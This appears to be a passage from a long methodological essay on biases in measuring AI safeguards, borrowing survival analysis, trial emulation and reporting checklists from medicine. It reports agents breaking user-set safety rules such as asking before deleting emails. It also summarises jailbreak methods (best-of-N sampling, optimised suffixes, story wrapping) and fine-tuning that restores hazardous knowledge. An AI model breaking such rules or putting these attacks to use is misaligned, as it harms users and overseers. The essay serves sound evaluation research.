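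A chart of incidents by day would reveal the mistake, because the whole gap appears in the first 30 days, when nobody had the safeguard. *Detecting Selection Bias in Observational Studies* (Mohyuddin and Prasad, 2023) recommends this check for medical research. It describes a study of a heart device meant to prevent strokes, where patients with the device had a lower death rate from day 0. The device could not work that fast, so the patients who got it were probably already healthier. The check requires knowing roughly how quickly an intervention could act, and it is less useful for an output filter, which could prevent harm from the first message.

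If the analyst counts from day 30 among the 740 accounts that were then free of incidents, both groups show 45 percent. For this comparison, both groups must start on day 30. Starting the protected accounts on day 30 and the others at sign-up, and following each for 60 days, would give 45 percent against 57 percent. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* warns about this mistake, which is easy to miss because the start dates are consistent within each group.

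Comparing old accounts with new ones can also mislead. In a hypothetical service, a fifth of new accounts have a 30 percent monthly chance of an incident, the rest have a 1 percent chance, and the company closes any account after its first incident. New accounts have an average rate of 6.8 percent a month. After six months, most of the risky accounts have been closed, and the average rate among those still open is 1.9 percent. A safeguard with no effect would seem to prevent 72 percent of incidents if only the six-month-old accounts had it, and to more than triple the rate if only the new accounts had it.

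Research on hormone therapy after menopause had this problem. Hansford and colleagues describe an observational study in which women already taking hormones had less heart disease than women who weren't, whereas a later randomised trial found that starting hormones raised the risk. Women who developed heart disease soon after starting were less likely to be in the observational study's hormone group. Other researchers used the same observational data to compare women who started hormones with women who didn't, and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

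A badly chosen start date can also make an intervention look less effective than it is, even in a randomised trial. Gonçalves and Suzuki, in *Immortal time bias from selection*, construct a randomised trial in which a drug cuts deaths in the first week by 30 percentage points, from 82 to 52 percent. If the researchers include only patients who survive the first three days, the difference shrinks to 24 points. This analysis leaves out the drug's early benefit, since 50 percent of untreated patients die in those three days and only 20 percent of treated ones do. A company could understate a safeguard's benefit in the same way if it treated the first few days of a randomised rollout as a settling-in period and dropped every account that had an incident during it.

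### Imitating a trial with logs

Target trial emulation means designing the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitating it with existing data. The analyst first writes down each part of the imagined trial, then works out how to reproduce it from the logs. For the 1,000 accounts, the parts that Hansford and colleagues list could look like this:

| Part of the trial | Choice in the example | What the logs must contain |
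|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accounts 30 days old, with no incident and no earlier safeguard | Sign-up dates, past incidents and past settings |
| Strategies | Turn the safeguard on at day 30, or leave it off | The time of every change, and the safeguard's version |
| Assignment | Random, or adjusted for whatever influenced the real choice | The reasons for the choice, such as earlier warnings |
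| Follow-up | Day 30 to day 90 | Dates of activity and account closure |
| Outcome | First harmful incident, by one fixed definition | Stored conversations, or the detector's version on each date |
| Comparison | 60-day risk by status at day 30, whatever happens later | The original status, even if it later changes |

The final part is a plan for the analysis, and a checklist called TARGET covers how to report the result. Even with the right dates, the groups can still differ in other ways. If staff turned on the safeguard for accounts that worried them, it will look less effective than it is, unless the logs record what worried them and the analyst adjusts for it. If cautious users chose the safeguard, it will look more effective than it is.

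Safeguards rarely reach all accounts on the same day, and an account that never gets one has no obvious start date. Following *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, the analyst can match each account that gets a safeguard with an eligible account that doesn't, and start follow-up for both on that date. The analyst can also imitate a new trial every week, comparing accounts that get the safeguard that week with eligible accounts that don't, and then pool the results. The same account can then serve as a control in March and a protected account in April.

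Weekly or monthly trials of this kind can change a result completely. An early study of statins found that people who had taken them for more than four years had 77 percent lower odds of lung cancer. That comparison included immortal time, since people had to stay in the study for years to count as long-term users. According to Hansford and colleagues, a reanalysis that imitated a sequence of trials found no effect on cancer, with a rate ratio of 1.02 (interval 0.99 to 1.05). Randomised trials had also found no effect.

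Policies that allow a delay are harder to study. If the policy is to protect an account within 30 days of sign-up, nobody can tell on the first day which accounts will follow it. In the clone-censor-weight method, the analyst copies every account into both strategies, stops counting a copy when the account departs from that copy's strategy, and gives the remaining copies extra weight to stand in for the ones removed.

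In the example, all 1,000 accounts start in both strategies, so the 260 early incidents count in both. On day 30, each strategy drops half of its 740 remaining copies and counts the other half double. Each strategy ends up with 260 + 2 × 168, or 596 incidents per 1,000 accounts, which is the correct 90-day risk of about 60 percent. Doubling works because the company chose at random which accounts got the safeguard. Otherwise, the weights have to reflect each account's chance of getting it, which the analyst can only estimate.

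Hansford and colleagues describe a case in which this method resolved a conflict between observational studies and a trial of chemotherapy for colon cancer. Classifying patients by how long they ended up being treated made a shorter course appear to more than triple the death rate. With cloning and weighting, the ratio of death rates was 0.96, the same as in the trial, although the interval was much wider (0.43 to 2.14, against 0.85 to 1.08 in the trial).

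### Protection that switches on and off

Another remedy is to treat protection as a status that changes over time, and to count days instead of accounts. Each account contributes unprotected days until it gets the safeguard and protected days afterwards. It stops contributing after its first incident. In the example, the two ways of allocating the first 30 days give these results:

| When protected accounts start to count as protected | Incidents and days, protected | Incidents and days, unprotected |
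|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | 168 in 27,900 (0.60% per day) | 428 in 31,700 (1.35% per day) |
| On day 30, when they get the safeguard | 168 in 16,800 (1.00% per day) | 428 in 42,800 (1.00% per day) |

The first row counts 11,100 days on which nobody had the safeguard as days with it, which makes the safeguard appear to cut the daily rate by 55 percent. *Immortal Person-Time Bias in Observational Studies* (Mittleman, 2026) describes the same error in a study of statins and diabetes, where about 43 percent of non-users' time had been counted as users' time. The apparent reduction in deaths became much smaller when researchers treated statin use as something that changes over time.

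This approach needs the exact times when each account's protection started and stopped, and the times of incidents. If the company turns on the safeguard when a user starts to show signs of distress, the protected days will tend to be the riskier ones, and the safeguard will look less effective than it is. Adjusting for this requires a record of the warning signs as they appeared.

### Randomising the start date

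If the safeguard isn't live yet, the company can avoid most of these problems by choosing each account's start date at random. It might give the safeguard to 500 accounts on day 0 and to another 500 on day 30, then compare the two groups over the first 30 days. Both groups will experience the same model updates, news events and changes in detection. A larger rollout could add a new group each week, so that the company can compare protected and unprotected accounts on every date until the last group starts. Every account eventually gets the safeguard, which is easier to defend than withholding it from a permanent control group.

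The logs need to record both the assigned and actual start dates. If the safeguard fails to install on some accounts, comparing by actual date would reintroduce selection, so the main analysis should use the assigned date, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. The design measures long-term effects poorly because the unprotected group disappears as more accounts get the safeguard. Comparing only accounts that are still free of incidents after several weeks also makes a working safeguard's later effect look smaller, because more high-risk accounts will remain in the protected group.

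People who have accounts in both groups could also shrink the measured effect, because their experience with one account may affect how they use the other.

### Before and after a launch

A comparison of failure rates before and after a launch also includes the effects of other model updates, changes in users and changes in detection.

For example, a chatbot might fail in 20 percent of conversations about acute crises and 2 percent of milder ones. If acute crises fall from half of all sensitive conversations to a quarter, the overall failure rate drops from 11 to 6.5 percent, a 41 percent reduction without any change to the chatbot. A shift toward acute crises would hide a real improvement.

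The choice of detector can have as large an effect when the relevant messages are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million messages are sensitive, and a detector finds 800 of them while flagging 1,200 ordinary messages by mistake. If 160 of those 800 get bad answers and none of the ordinary messages do, the failure rate among flagged messages is 8 percent. A broader detector that finds the same 800 but flags 3,200 ordinary messages would halve the rate to 4 percent, and a stricter one that flags fewer ordinary messages would raise it.

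OpenAI's account of its October 2025 update shows which of these possibilities an outsider can check. The results for psychosis and mania appeared earlier, and OpenAI published these for the other two areas, again measured against the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model or the older GPT-4o:

| Evidence | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI | Compared with | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
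| Live traffic | 65% fewer responses below standard | About 80% fewer | August 15 version | Not published |
| Clinicians' ratings | 52% fewer undesired answers | 42% fewer | GPT-4o | 630 and 507 |
| Automated tests | Compliance up from 77% to 91% | Up from 50% to 97% | August 15 version | More than 1,000 conversations in each area |

For live traffic, OpenAI doesn't publish the dates of either measurement period, the number of conversations or the failure rates themselves. It estimates that 0.03 percent of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment, so finding 1,000 of them would take about 3.3 million messages. The sample sizes for the clinicians' reviews, including 677 for psychosis and mania, add up to 1,814, and OpenAI reports that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Each sample size therefore probably counts responses from all the models compared, so there were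 fewer for each model.

Other safeguards changed around the same time. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and add parental controls within the next month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying in late September that OpenAI had begun testing its routing system and that the system could switch models for a single message. The October account also mentions reminders to take breaks and wider access to crisis hotlines.

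OpenAI is fairly open about this overlap for suicide and self-harm, saying it observed the 65 percent reduction while rolling out both the new model and additional safeguards. It attributes the 80 percent reduction for emotional reliance to the update. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the live figures include messages that went to other models. If they do, they may combine the effects of the update and the routing. If they don't, and routing removed the hardest messages, the default model had easier messages to handle in October. Outsiders also can't check whether the company used the same detectors and grading rules for both periods. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that any of this distorted the figures.

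Changes in users and detection don't affect the automated tests, because both versions answer the same prompts. But the choice of prompts can favour the newer version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each fail independently on a random fifth of prompts, and testers keep only the prompts that the old one fails, the old model will score zero and the new one about 80 percent. It is unclear how many of OpenAI's prompts came from failures of the August version.

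Two of the tests were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August version retrospectively. Failures fell by 95 percent on the new emotional reliance test and by nearly as much on the new mental health test, but by only 44 and 47 percent on two older self-harm tests. The choice of prompts could explain some of this difference. A more innocent explanation is that the August version had more room to improve on the new tests, where it did much worse, and that OpenAI had worked hard on those problems.

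The update also changed behaviour that had little to do with distress. In the same OpenAI results, failures fell by 58 percent on a test of sexually exploitative content and by 29 percent on one about non-violent crime, and rose slightly on one about extremism. Even a fair comparison of the two versions would therefore measure the combined effect of everything that changed between August and October, of which the mental health work was only a part.

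In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a safety update improved safe responses across multiple conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. This appears to compare the same model with and without the update, but the starting rates are again missing.

For live traffic, a company could send a random sample of recent messages to both the old and new versions and score all the answers with the same detector and grading rules. This would separate the effect of the update from changes in users and detection. It would measure the effect on only the next answer, because what a user writes afterwards depends on which answer they saw.

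## Unequal attempts, conversation lengths and amounts of training

Two arms can share a time zero and still get unequal exposure, whether in attempts, conversation turns or training tokens.

### One try or 392

If each try at a harmful goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

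With a 1 percent chance per try, this comes to 10 percent for 10 tries, 60 percent for 90 and 98 percent for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison from 2023, in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two ways to get harmful answers from Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. Huang's team reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an older one. Their method varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and used a scoring model to pick the worst. The older method spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to the prompt, then drew a single answer.

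The higher rate doesn't show that the newer method is stronger. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a 0.56 percent chance per try would be enough to produce an 89 percent success rate over 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, a single answer from the newer method succeeded about 20 percent of the time under most settings, compared with 31 percent for the older method in the original paper. The older method might well have done better if each had been given one try. They suggest that a fairer test would also give the older method 392 tries, using its intermediate strings.

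In the survival analogy, if 30 percent of surviving patients die each year on either drug, 49 percent are alive after two years and 34 percent after three. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one would therefore make the new drug appear to save 15 patients in every 100, even though it is no better than the old one.

Extra tries may also explain much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks. One large evaluation gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per prompt but gave the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests succeeded 31 percent of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each with highly random sampling, at least one answer succeeded for 83 percent of them. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation reached 88 percent, and most others stayed below 60. The two studies used different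 judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. Some of the requests were also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, so 83 percent overstates how often repetition gets harmful help.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing how many answers each attack method gets from the model can reverse the methods' ranking. They attacked Vicuna, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests. A method that rewords the request succeeded on 64 percent of them with up to 25 answers per request, while one that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32 percent with one answer. With at most five answers each, the rewording method fell to 16 percent and the story method rose to 66 percent. The change also left the rewording method with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

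They also sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B. The model complied with none of the 50 requests when each was tried once, but when each was tried 100 times, their strictest judge counted a success on half of them. These results are compatible because, by the rule of three, no successes in 50 is consistent with an average rate of up to about 6 percent, and a rate of only 0.7 percent per try would produce a success within 100 tries half the time. But the judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers would report success on 63 percent of goals after 100 tries, even if the model never complied. Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers informally by hand and estimated the true figure at about 42 percent.

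### One safeguard, several budgets

Giving both arms the same number of tries makes the comparison fair, but the size of the effect still depends on what that number is. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of success per try from 2 to 1 percent on every prompt:

| Tries per prompt | Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 48% |
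| 100 | 87% | 63% | 27% |
| 392 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The difference in percentage points rises from 1 to a peak of about 25 at 69 tries, then shrinks. A developer could truthfully say that this safeguard halves successful attacks, based on the single-try figure, or that it makes almost no difference, based on the last row. The single-try figure is appropriate for a service where people rarely ask twice, and the last row for an attacker who can run a script overnight.

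Nobody can convert one of these figures into another without knowing how much the prompts differ. Here are three sets of prompts that all have an average success rate of 1 percent on a single try:

| Tries per prompt | Every prompt has a 1% chance | Chances vary smoothly | One prompt in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 10% |
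| 392 | 98% | 80% | 10% |

The middle column assumes that the chance p of success on one try follows a beta distribution across prompts, in which p is below 1 percent for 63 percent of prompts. The average of (1 − p)ᴷ, the chance that all K tries fail, is then 99/(99 + K), so the success rate is K/(99 + K). For a given average p, variation among prompts always lowers the success rate, because extra tries are wasted on prompts that have already succeeded and do little for the hardest ones.

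Randomness in a model's answers can therefore make it look more vulnerable without changing its average behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature barely changed the single-try rate, except at the highest temperatures, but increased the best-of-49 rate. Many prompts that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while others succeeded less often. If a safeguard were tested at a lower temperature than the undefended model, a best-of-49 comparison would overstate the safeguard's effect.

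Researchers disagree about how to extrapolate success rates to larger numbers of tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover from polynomial to exponential growth in the success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law and that the crossover could come from the limited number of prompts in the data. It also describes earlier work that used a beta distribution to extrapolate from 100 samples to 1,000. It proposes a log-normal distribution instead, which has fewer prompts with chances of success very close to zero. The three sets of prompts in the table would reach nearly 100, 91 and 10 percent after 1,000 tries, so the choice of distribution matters. I would trust a measured rate at 1,000 tries much more than any of these formulas.

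Going in the other direction is safe. If a team makes n tries on a prompt and c succeed, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With 2 successes in 100 tries, the estimate for 10 tries is 19 percent. A team that gave one arm 100 tries and the other 10 can use this to compare both at 10, provided it recorded every try and didn't stop at the first success. The formula also assumes that tries are interchangeable, so it doesn't work for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

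### Conversations of different lengths

Each turn of a conversation gives the model another chance to fail. If a model has a 5 percent chance of failing on each turn, it will fail in 23 percent of five-turn conversations and 40 percent of ten-turn ones. Testing a useless safeguard for five turns and the undefended model for ten would show a 44 percent reduction in the failure rate, and swapping the lengths would make the safeguard look harmful.

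The chance of failure per turn can change as a conversation grows. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents still follow a safety rule, such as asking before deleting emails, long after the user stated it. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of cases when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, compared with 1 percent when the history was short or the user repeated it. Shen and colleagues also prove that if an agent that hasn't yet broken the rule always has at least a chance ε of breaking it at the next opportunity, it will break it within n opportunities with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the opportunities aren't independent. With ε at 1 percent, that is at least 63 percent over 100 opportunities. This condition is hard to meet, because tasks that have gone well for a long time may be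 the ones with very little risk.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse, keeps track of when failures occur. A survival curve gives the share of conversations that are still free of failure after each turn. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares that get through each turn:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

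where nᵢ is the number of conversations that reach turn i without a failure and dᵢ is the number that fail on it.

Suppose a team runs 100 scripted dialogues. On the first turn, 10 fail and another 30 stay safe but end there. Of the 60 that continue, 12 fail on the second turn. By a simple count, 22 of the 100 fail and 78 percent stay safe. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of staying safe for two turns is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent, because it calculates the second-turn rate from only the 60 dialogues that had a second turn. The 30 short dialogues are called censored observations because the team knows they stayed safe for one turn but not how much longer they would have.

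Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SaFeR-Steer*, which trains models that read images and text to stay safe over several turns. They followed each conversation for up to ten turns and counted a failure at the first turn where a judge scored the answer below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The estimated chance of completing all ten turns without a failure was 4 percent for the base model and 71 percent after training.

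The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0 or 1, so this count of failures includes refusals that were curt but harmless. With the threshold at 0, only answers that the judge considered harmful count as failures, and the survival rates are higher: 9 percent before training and 80 percent after. The improvement is large at either threshold, but survival at the threshold of 0 is closer to what most people would call safety.

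The test dialogues vary in length, and just under half have seven or more turns. Before training, 18 percent of the smaller model's dialogues contained no unsafe answer, but the estimated survival to turn 8 was 6 percent. After training, both figures were 68 percent. The improvement was therefore 50 percentage points by the simple count and 62 by the survival curve. Part of this difference may come from how Hu and colleagues defined an unsafe answer in the simple count.

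They also tested the smaller model on SafeMT, a separate benchmark, and reported attack success by dialogue length:

| Turns in the dialogue | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The benefit of training halves between two turns and eight. Someone who reported only the shortest dialogues would conclude that training prevents three quarters of attacks. The comparison within each row is fair, but the rows contain different dialogues, which is probably why the untrained model does better at eight turns than at four.

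Restricted mean survival time is the area under a survival curve up to a chosen limit. This equals the average turn at which conversations fail, with those that reach the limit without failing counted at the limit. Suppose two models each fail in half of their ten-turn conversations, one always on turn 1 and the other always on turn 9. Their ten-turn survival is the same, but their restricted means are 5.5 and 9.5 turns, because a successful attack on the second model takes eight more turns.

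The restricted mean depends strongly on the limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The restricted mean was 16.47 steps, but 82 percent of the agents waited to the end. The steps are numbered 0 to 19, so those agents alone seem to account for about 95 percent of the mean. A limit of 50 steps would have produced a very different mean, so two restricted means are comparable only if they use the same limit.

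Attacks can also have different goals. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many strategies a tester tries before one works, and models the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The model gives each harmful goal its own baseline chance and estimates how much a factor such as the attack's language multiplies it. This keeps a language from looking more dangerous just because its attacks had easier goals. The method assumes that the multiplier stays the same from one strategy to the next, which might not hold if a defence only delays success.

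### When censoring misleads

Censoring every conversation at the same turn limit doesn't bias the curve up to that limit, but it leaves the rest unknown. If training delays a model's first failure from turn 6 to turn 12, a ten-turn test will show no failures after training, and a twenty-turn test will show the same final failure rate with or without the training.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that conversations that ended would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continued, so it goes wrong when conversations end early for reasons connected to their risk. Scripts can easily break this assumption. Suppose 500 dialogues have five turns and 500 have ten, and each contains one dangerous request, in the last turn, where the model fails 20 percent of the time. The true share of safe dialogues is 80 percent. But the curve drops to 90 percent at turn 5, when 100 of 1,000 dialogues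 fail, and then to 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent, at turn 10. The 72 percent figure describes a ten-turn conversation with two chances of a dangerous request, which nobody tested. SaFeR-Steer's dialogues also escalate and vary in length, so its survival figures for later turns could be somewhat too low in both arms.

A safeguard that ends conversations causes a different problem. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations would lead to a harmful answer, and a filter closes 10 of these on turn 2. The other 10 fail later. If the team treats the closed conversations as censored, the curve ends at 80/90, or 89 percent. This is close to the 90 percent of conversations that stay safe for users with the filter on, but much too high as an estimate for the model without the filter, which would stay safe in only 80 percent. To measure the effect on users, the team should count a closed conversation as one that can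 no longer fail, as in the competing-risk strategy for crashed agents. To measure the model alone, it has to run a test with the filter off and let the conversations continue.

### Safety data early or late in training

Exposure also matters when the intervention happens during training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals, and for some models marked harmful passages with a special tag. These interventions started after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training, or never. Until then, the model saw only text that was already safe.

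Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten likeliest. SafeBeam, which relies on the tags, develops ten candidate answers at once and keeps discarding the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. The best starting point depended on the method and on when they tested the model:

| Stage or test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
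|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% (never was the least safe) | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on harmless maths problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimised strings of characters | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

A later start also means less intervention data. The period with interventions lasted 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens, so timing and amount changed together. If more safety data helps, the smaller amount makes a late start look worse than its timing alone would, and if too much does harm, it makes a late start look better.

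Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter in its own right because more intervention data didn't consistently make models safer. That result rules out more always being better, but not an effect of amount that peaks somewhere in the middle, which would produce the same pattern with ordinary sampling even if timing were irrelevant. With SafeBeam, the model that saw the most tags was the safest in three of the four rows, as expected if amount were what mattered. Their own explanation, that an early start lets training reinforce the link between tag and harm for longer, is also partly about amount. They also seem to have trained only one model per starting point, so some of the differences may come from random variation between training runs.

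A better experiment would vary timing and amount separately. Every model could train on 600 billion tokens in total, with safe text filling the rest:

| Arm | Period with intervention data | Share of tokens in that period | Total intervention data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0–100% | 4% | 24 billion tokens |
| Late, same share | 60–100% | 4% | 9.6 billion |
| Late, same total | 60–100% | 10% | 24 billion |
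| Early block | 0–40% | 10% | 24 billion |

Comparing "throughout" with "late, same share" repeats the original problem, because both the timing and the total amount of data change. Comparing the two late arms shows the effect of giving more data over the same period. The cleanest test of timing is "early block" against "late, same total", because these arms have the same amount of data at the same concentration and differ only in when they use it.

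The late block might still have a larger effect simply because the model saw it more recently. To find out whether its advantage lasts, the team could train both models on another 360 billion tokens of ordinary text, the same amount that follows the early block in pretraining. This test would need several runs per arm, which would be expensive even at this size.

Matching the amount of training data across methods is feasible. *DETER* (2026) compares a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove it afterwards. Both use the same total number of medical tokens, so a difference between their results can't come from one method using more medical data.

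### How much fine-tuning undoes a safeguard

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so developers measure the durability of safeguards by how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a harmful ability. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is fair in the amount of original training, since all of them had 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once to make up for what the filter removed.

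Filtered and unfiltered models start fine-tuning from different levels. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 45 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge and a filtered one scores 25 percent, and fine-tuning adds one point per 10 million tokens to either. To reach 50 percent, the unfiltered model needs 50 million tokens and the filtered one 250 million, so filtering seems to make the model five times as durable. To reach 70 percent, they need 250 and 450 million, and the ratio is only 1.8. In both cases the filter adds 200 million tokens to the attacker's work, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't slow learning, and a ratio could easily suggest that it does.

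A team can test whether filtering slows learning by comparing how many tokens each model needs to get from 50 to 60 percent. In the example, both need 100 million. If the filtered model needed more, it might be missing background knowledge that helps the other model learn.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) avoids part of the problem by giving every safeguard the same target, the performance of an unfiltered model. It uses medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens of further training to reach the target as a model treated with RMU, and one trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as many. The RMU model improved steeply almost at once and the filtered models more gradually, so a target halfway to full recovery would probably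 have made RMU look even weaker.

*DETER* uses the same target but divides each result by the number of tokens that the filtered model needs, so every other method's score depends on the quality of the filter. According to *DETER*, a filter set to balance missed documents against false alarms would leave 15 percent of medical documents in the training data, and even a few such documents make a model noticeably better at the subject. A model trained with a weak filter needs fewer tokens to reach the target, which makes other methods look more durable than they would against a strict filter.

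Studies using different measures have found that safeguards built in during pretraining tend to outlast those added later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that confining unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model during pretraining was more robust to fine-tuning than unlearning after training.

Testing at a single stopping point can make a weak safeguard look strong. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open models, then fine-tuned the defended and undefended versions at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. It measured harmfulness at 21 points during training, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and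 the undefended one at 0.528. Stopping this test early could have shown a large benefit that had almost disappeared by the end.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it sounds, because it includes increases as small as 0.022. The rise since release is also a poor measure of a defence. The undefended Zephyr model, for example, was already more harmful at release than most of its defended versions, so it had less room to get worse, and a defence could look bad merely because it started from a safer level. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend plotting harmfulness over the whole attack next to that of an undefended model, along with general ability. General ability matters in judging the one defence that held, which kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. Some of that model's apparent safety may just be incompetence, since it scored only 0.43 on general ability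 before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version.

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing durability across studies because the amount of text in a step varies. *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens per step, while each step in Zloczower and colleagues' attack covered eight short exchanges. Tokens are a better unit, but the same number of tokens can teach a model different amounts. Zloczower and colleagues went through 9,000 examples three times, which teaches a model less than 27,000 different examples would.

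A model that still resists attack when the test ends is also a censored observation. The 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.05 percent of what the model saw in its original training, so an attacker with enough text and computing power could train it for far longer. The result is best read as the minimum amount of training that kind of attack would need. If one safeguard fails and another outlasts the test, any estimate of how many times more training the second can withstand is only a lower bound.

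## Reporting standards taken from clinical trials

If one arm of a comparison got 392 tries and the other got one, readers can discount the result only if the researchers report both numbers. Medical journals have used checklists since the 1990s to get researchers to report such details. The checklists make stopping, losses and timing easier to see, but they don't correct the bias. Their effect on what researchers write is also less certain than their popularity suggests.

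### Registration and four medical checklists

Researchers register a trial by publishing a dated plan before they collect any data. A good plan fixes the sample size, the stopping rule, the main outcome and the treatment of missing results, so that anyone can later compare it with the paper. Readers know about the cut to the LoopSkill experiment only because the paper disclosed it. With a registered plan, they could have found the cut even if the paper had not mentioned it. A vague plan, such as "about 1,000 prompts", would reveal much less.

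Registration can also show that whole studies are missing. The developers of CONSORT-AI, a checklist for trials of medical AI, searched the American trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI. Of these, 62 were complete, and 7 of the completed trials had published results (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020). Only the registry made it possible to count the other 55, though some of them may have just finished.

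Medical registries may not accept trials of AI safeguards. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials that medical registries initially refused because neither measured a health outcome. The researchers had registered both in advance on the Open Science Framework, a general research archive that would also suit a study of chatbots.

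Three other checklists cover different stages and kinds of study. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items for the protocol, the document that sets out a trial before it starts. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 items for the report of a finished randomised trial. TARGET has 21 items for studies that use existing records to emulate a trial, and Cashin, Hansford and colleagues explain them in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. These are the items that bear most directly on the three faults:

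| Checklist | Stopping | Missing people or results | Timing and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT | Planned interim looks, the stopping rule, who sees the results and who decides | Plans to keep participants, follow those who quit treatment and handle missing data | Schedule of enrolment, treatment and measurements |
| CONSORT | Interim looks, the stopping rule and why the trial ended | Losses in each arm with reasons, and who is in each analysis | Dates of recruitment and follow-up, and the treatment people actually received |
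| TARGET | When and why follow-up ended | Missing data in each arm | Start of follow-up at assignment, and its length in each arm |
| CONSORT-AI | Nothing beyond CONSORT | Unusable inputs, and errors such as a failure to produce an output | Version of the algorithm |

SPIRIT's item on who sees interim results would be useful for AI companies, because the team that built a safeguard may also watch the results and decide when to stop testing. CONSORT-AI's item on the AI system's version matters because if the system is updated halfway through a trial, early and late participants get different treatments.

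CONSORT-AI includes an item on poor or unavailable input data. At the consensus meeting, 77 percent of the experts voted for its original wording, just below the 80 percent needed to include the item. After they reworded it, 97 percent were in favour.

### Revealing a fault and preventing it

These checklists are mostly reporting rules. A team could test a useless safeguard at the 5 percent level up to ten times as the data accumulate, stop at the first significant result, and report this accurately. It would satisfy CONSORT's items on interim looks and stopping, but its false positive rate would still be 19 percent. Preventing this requires a design rule, such as a lower significance threshold for each look.

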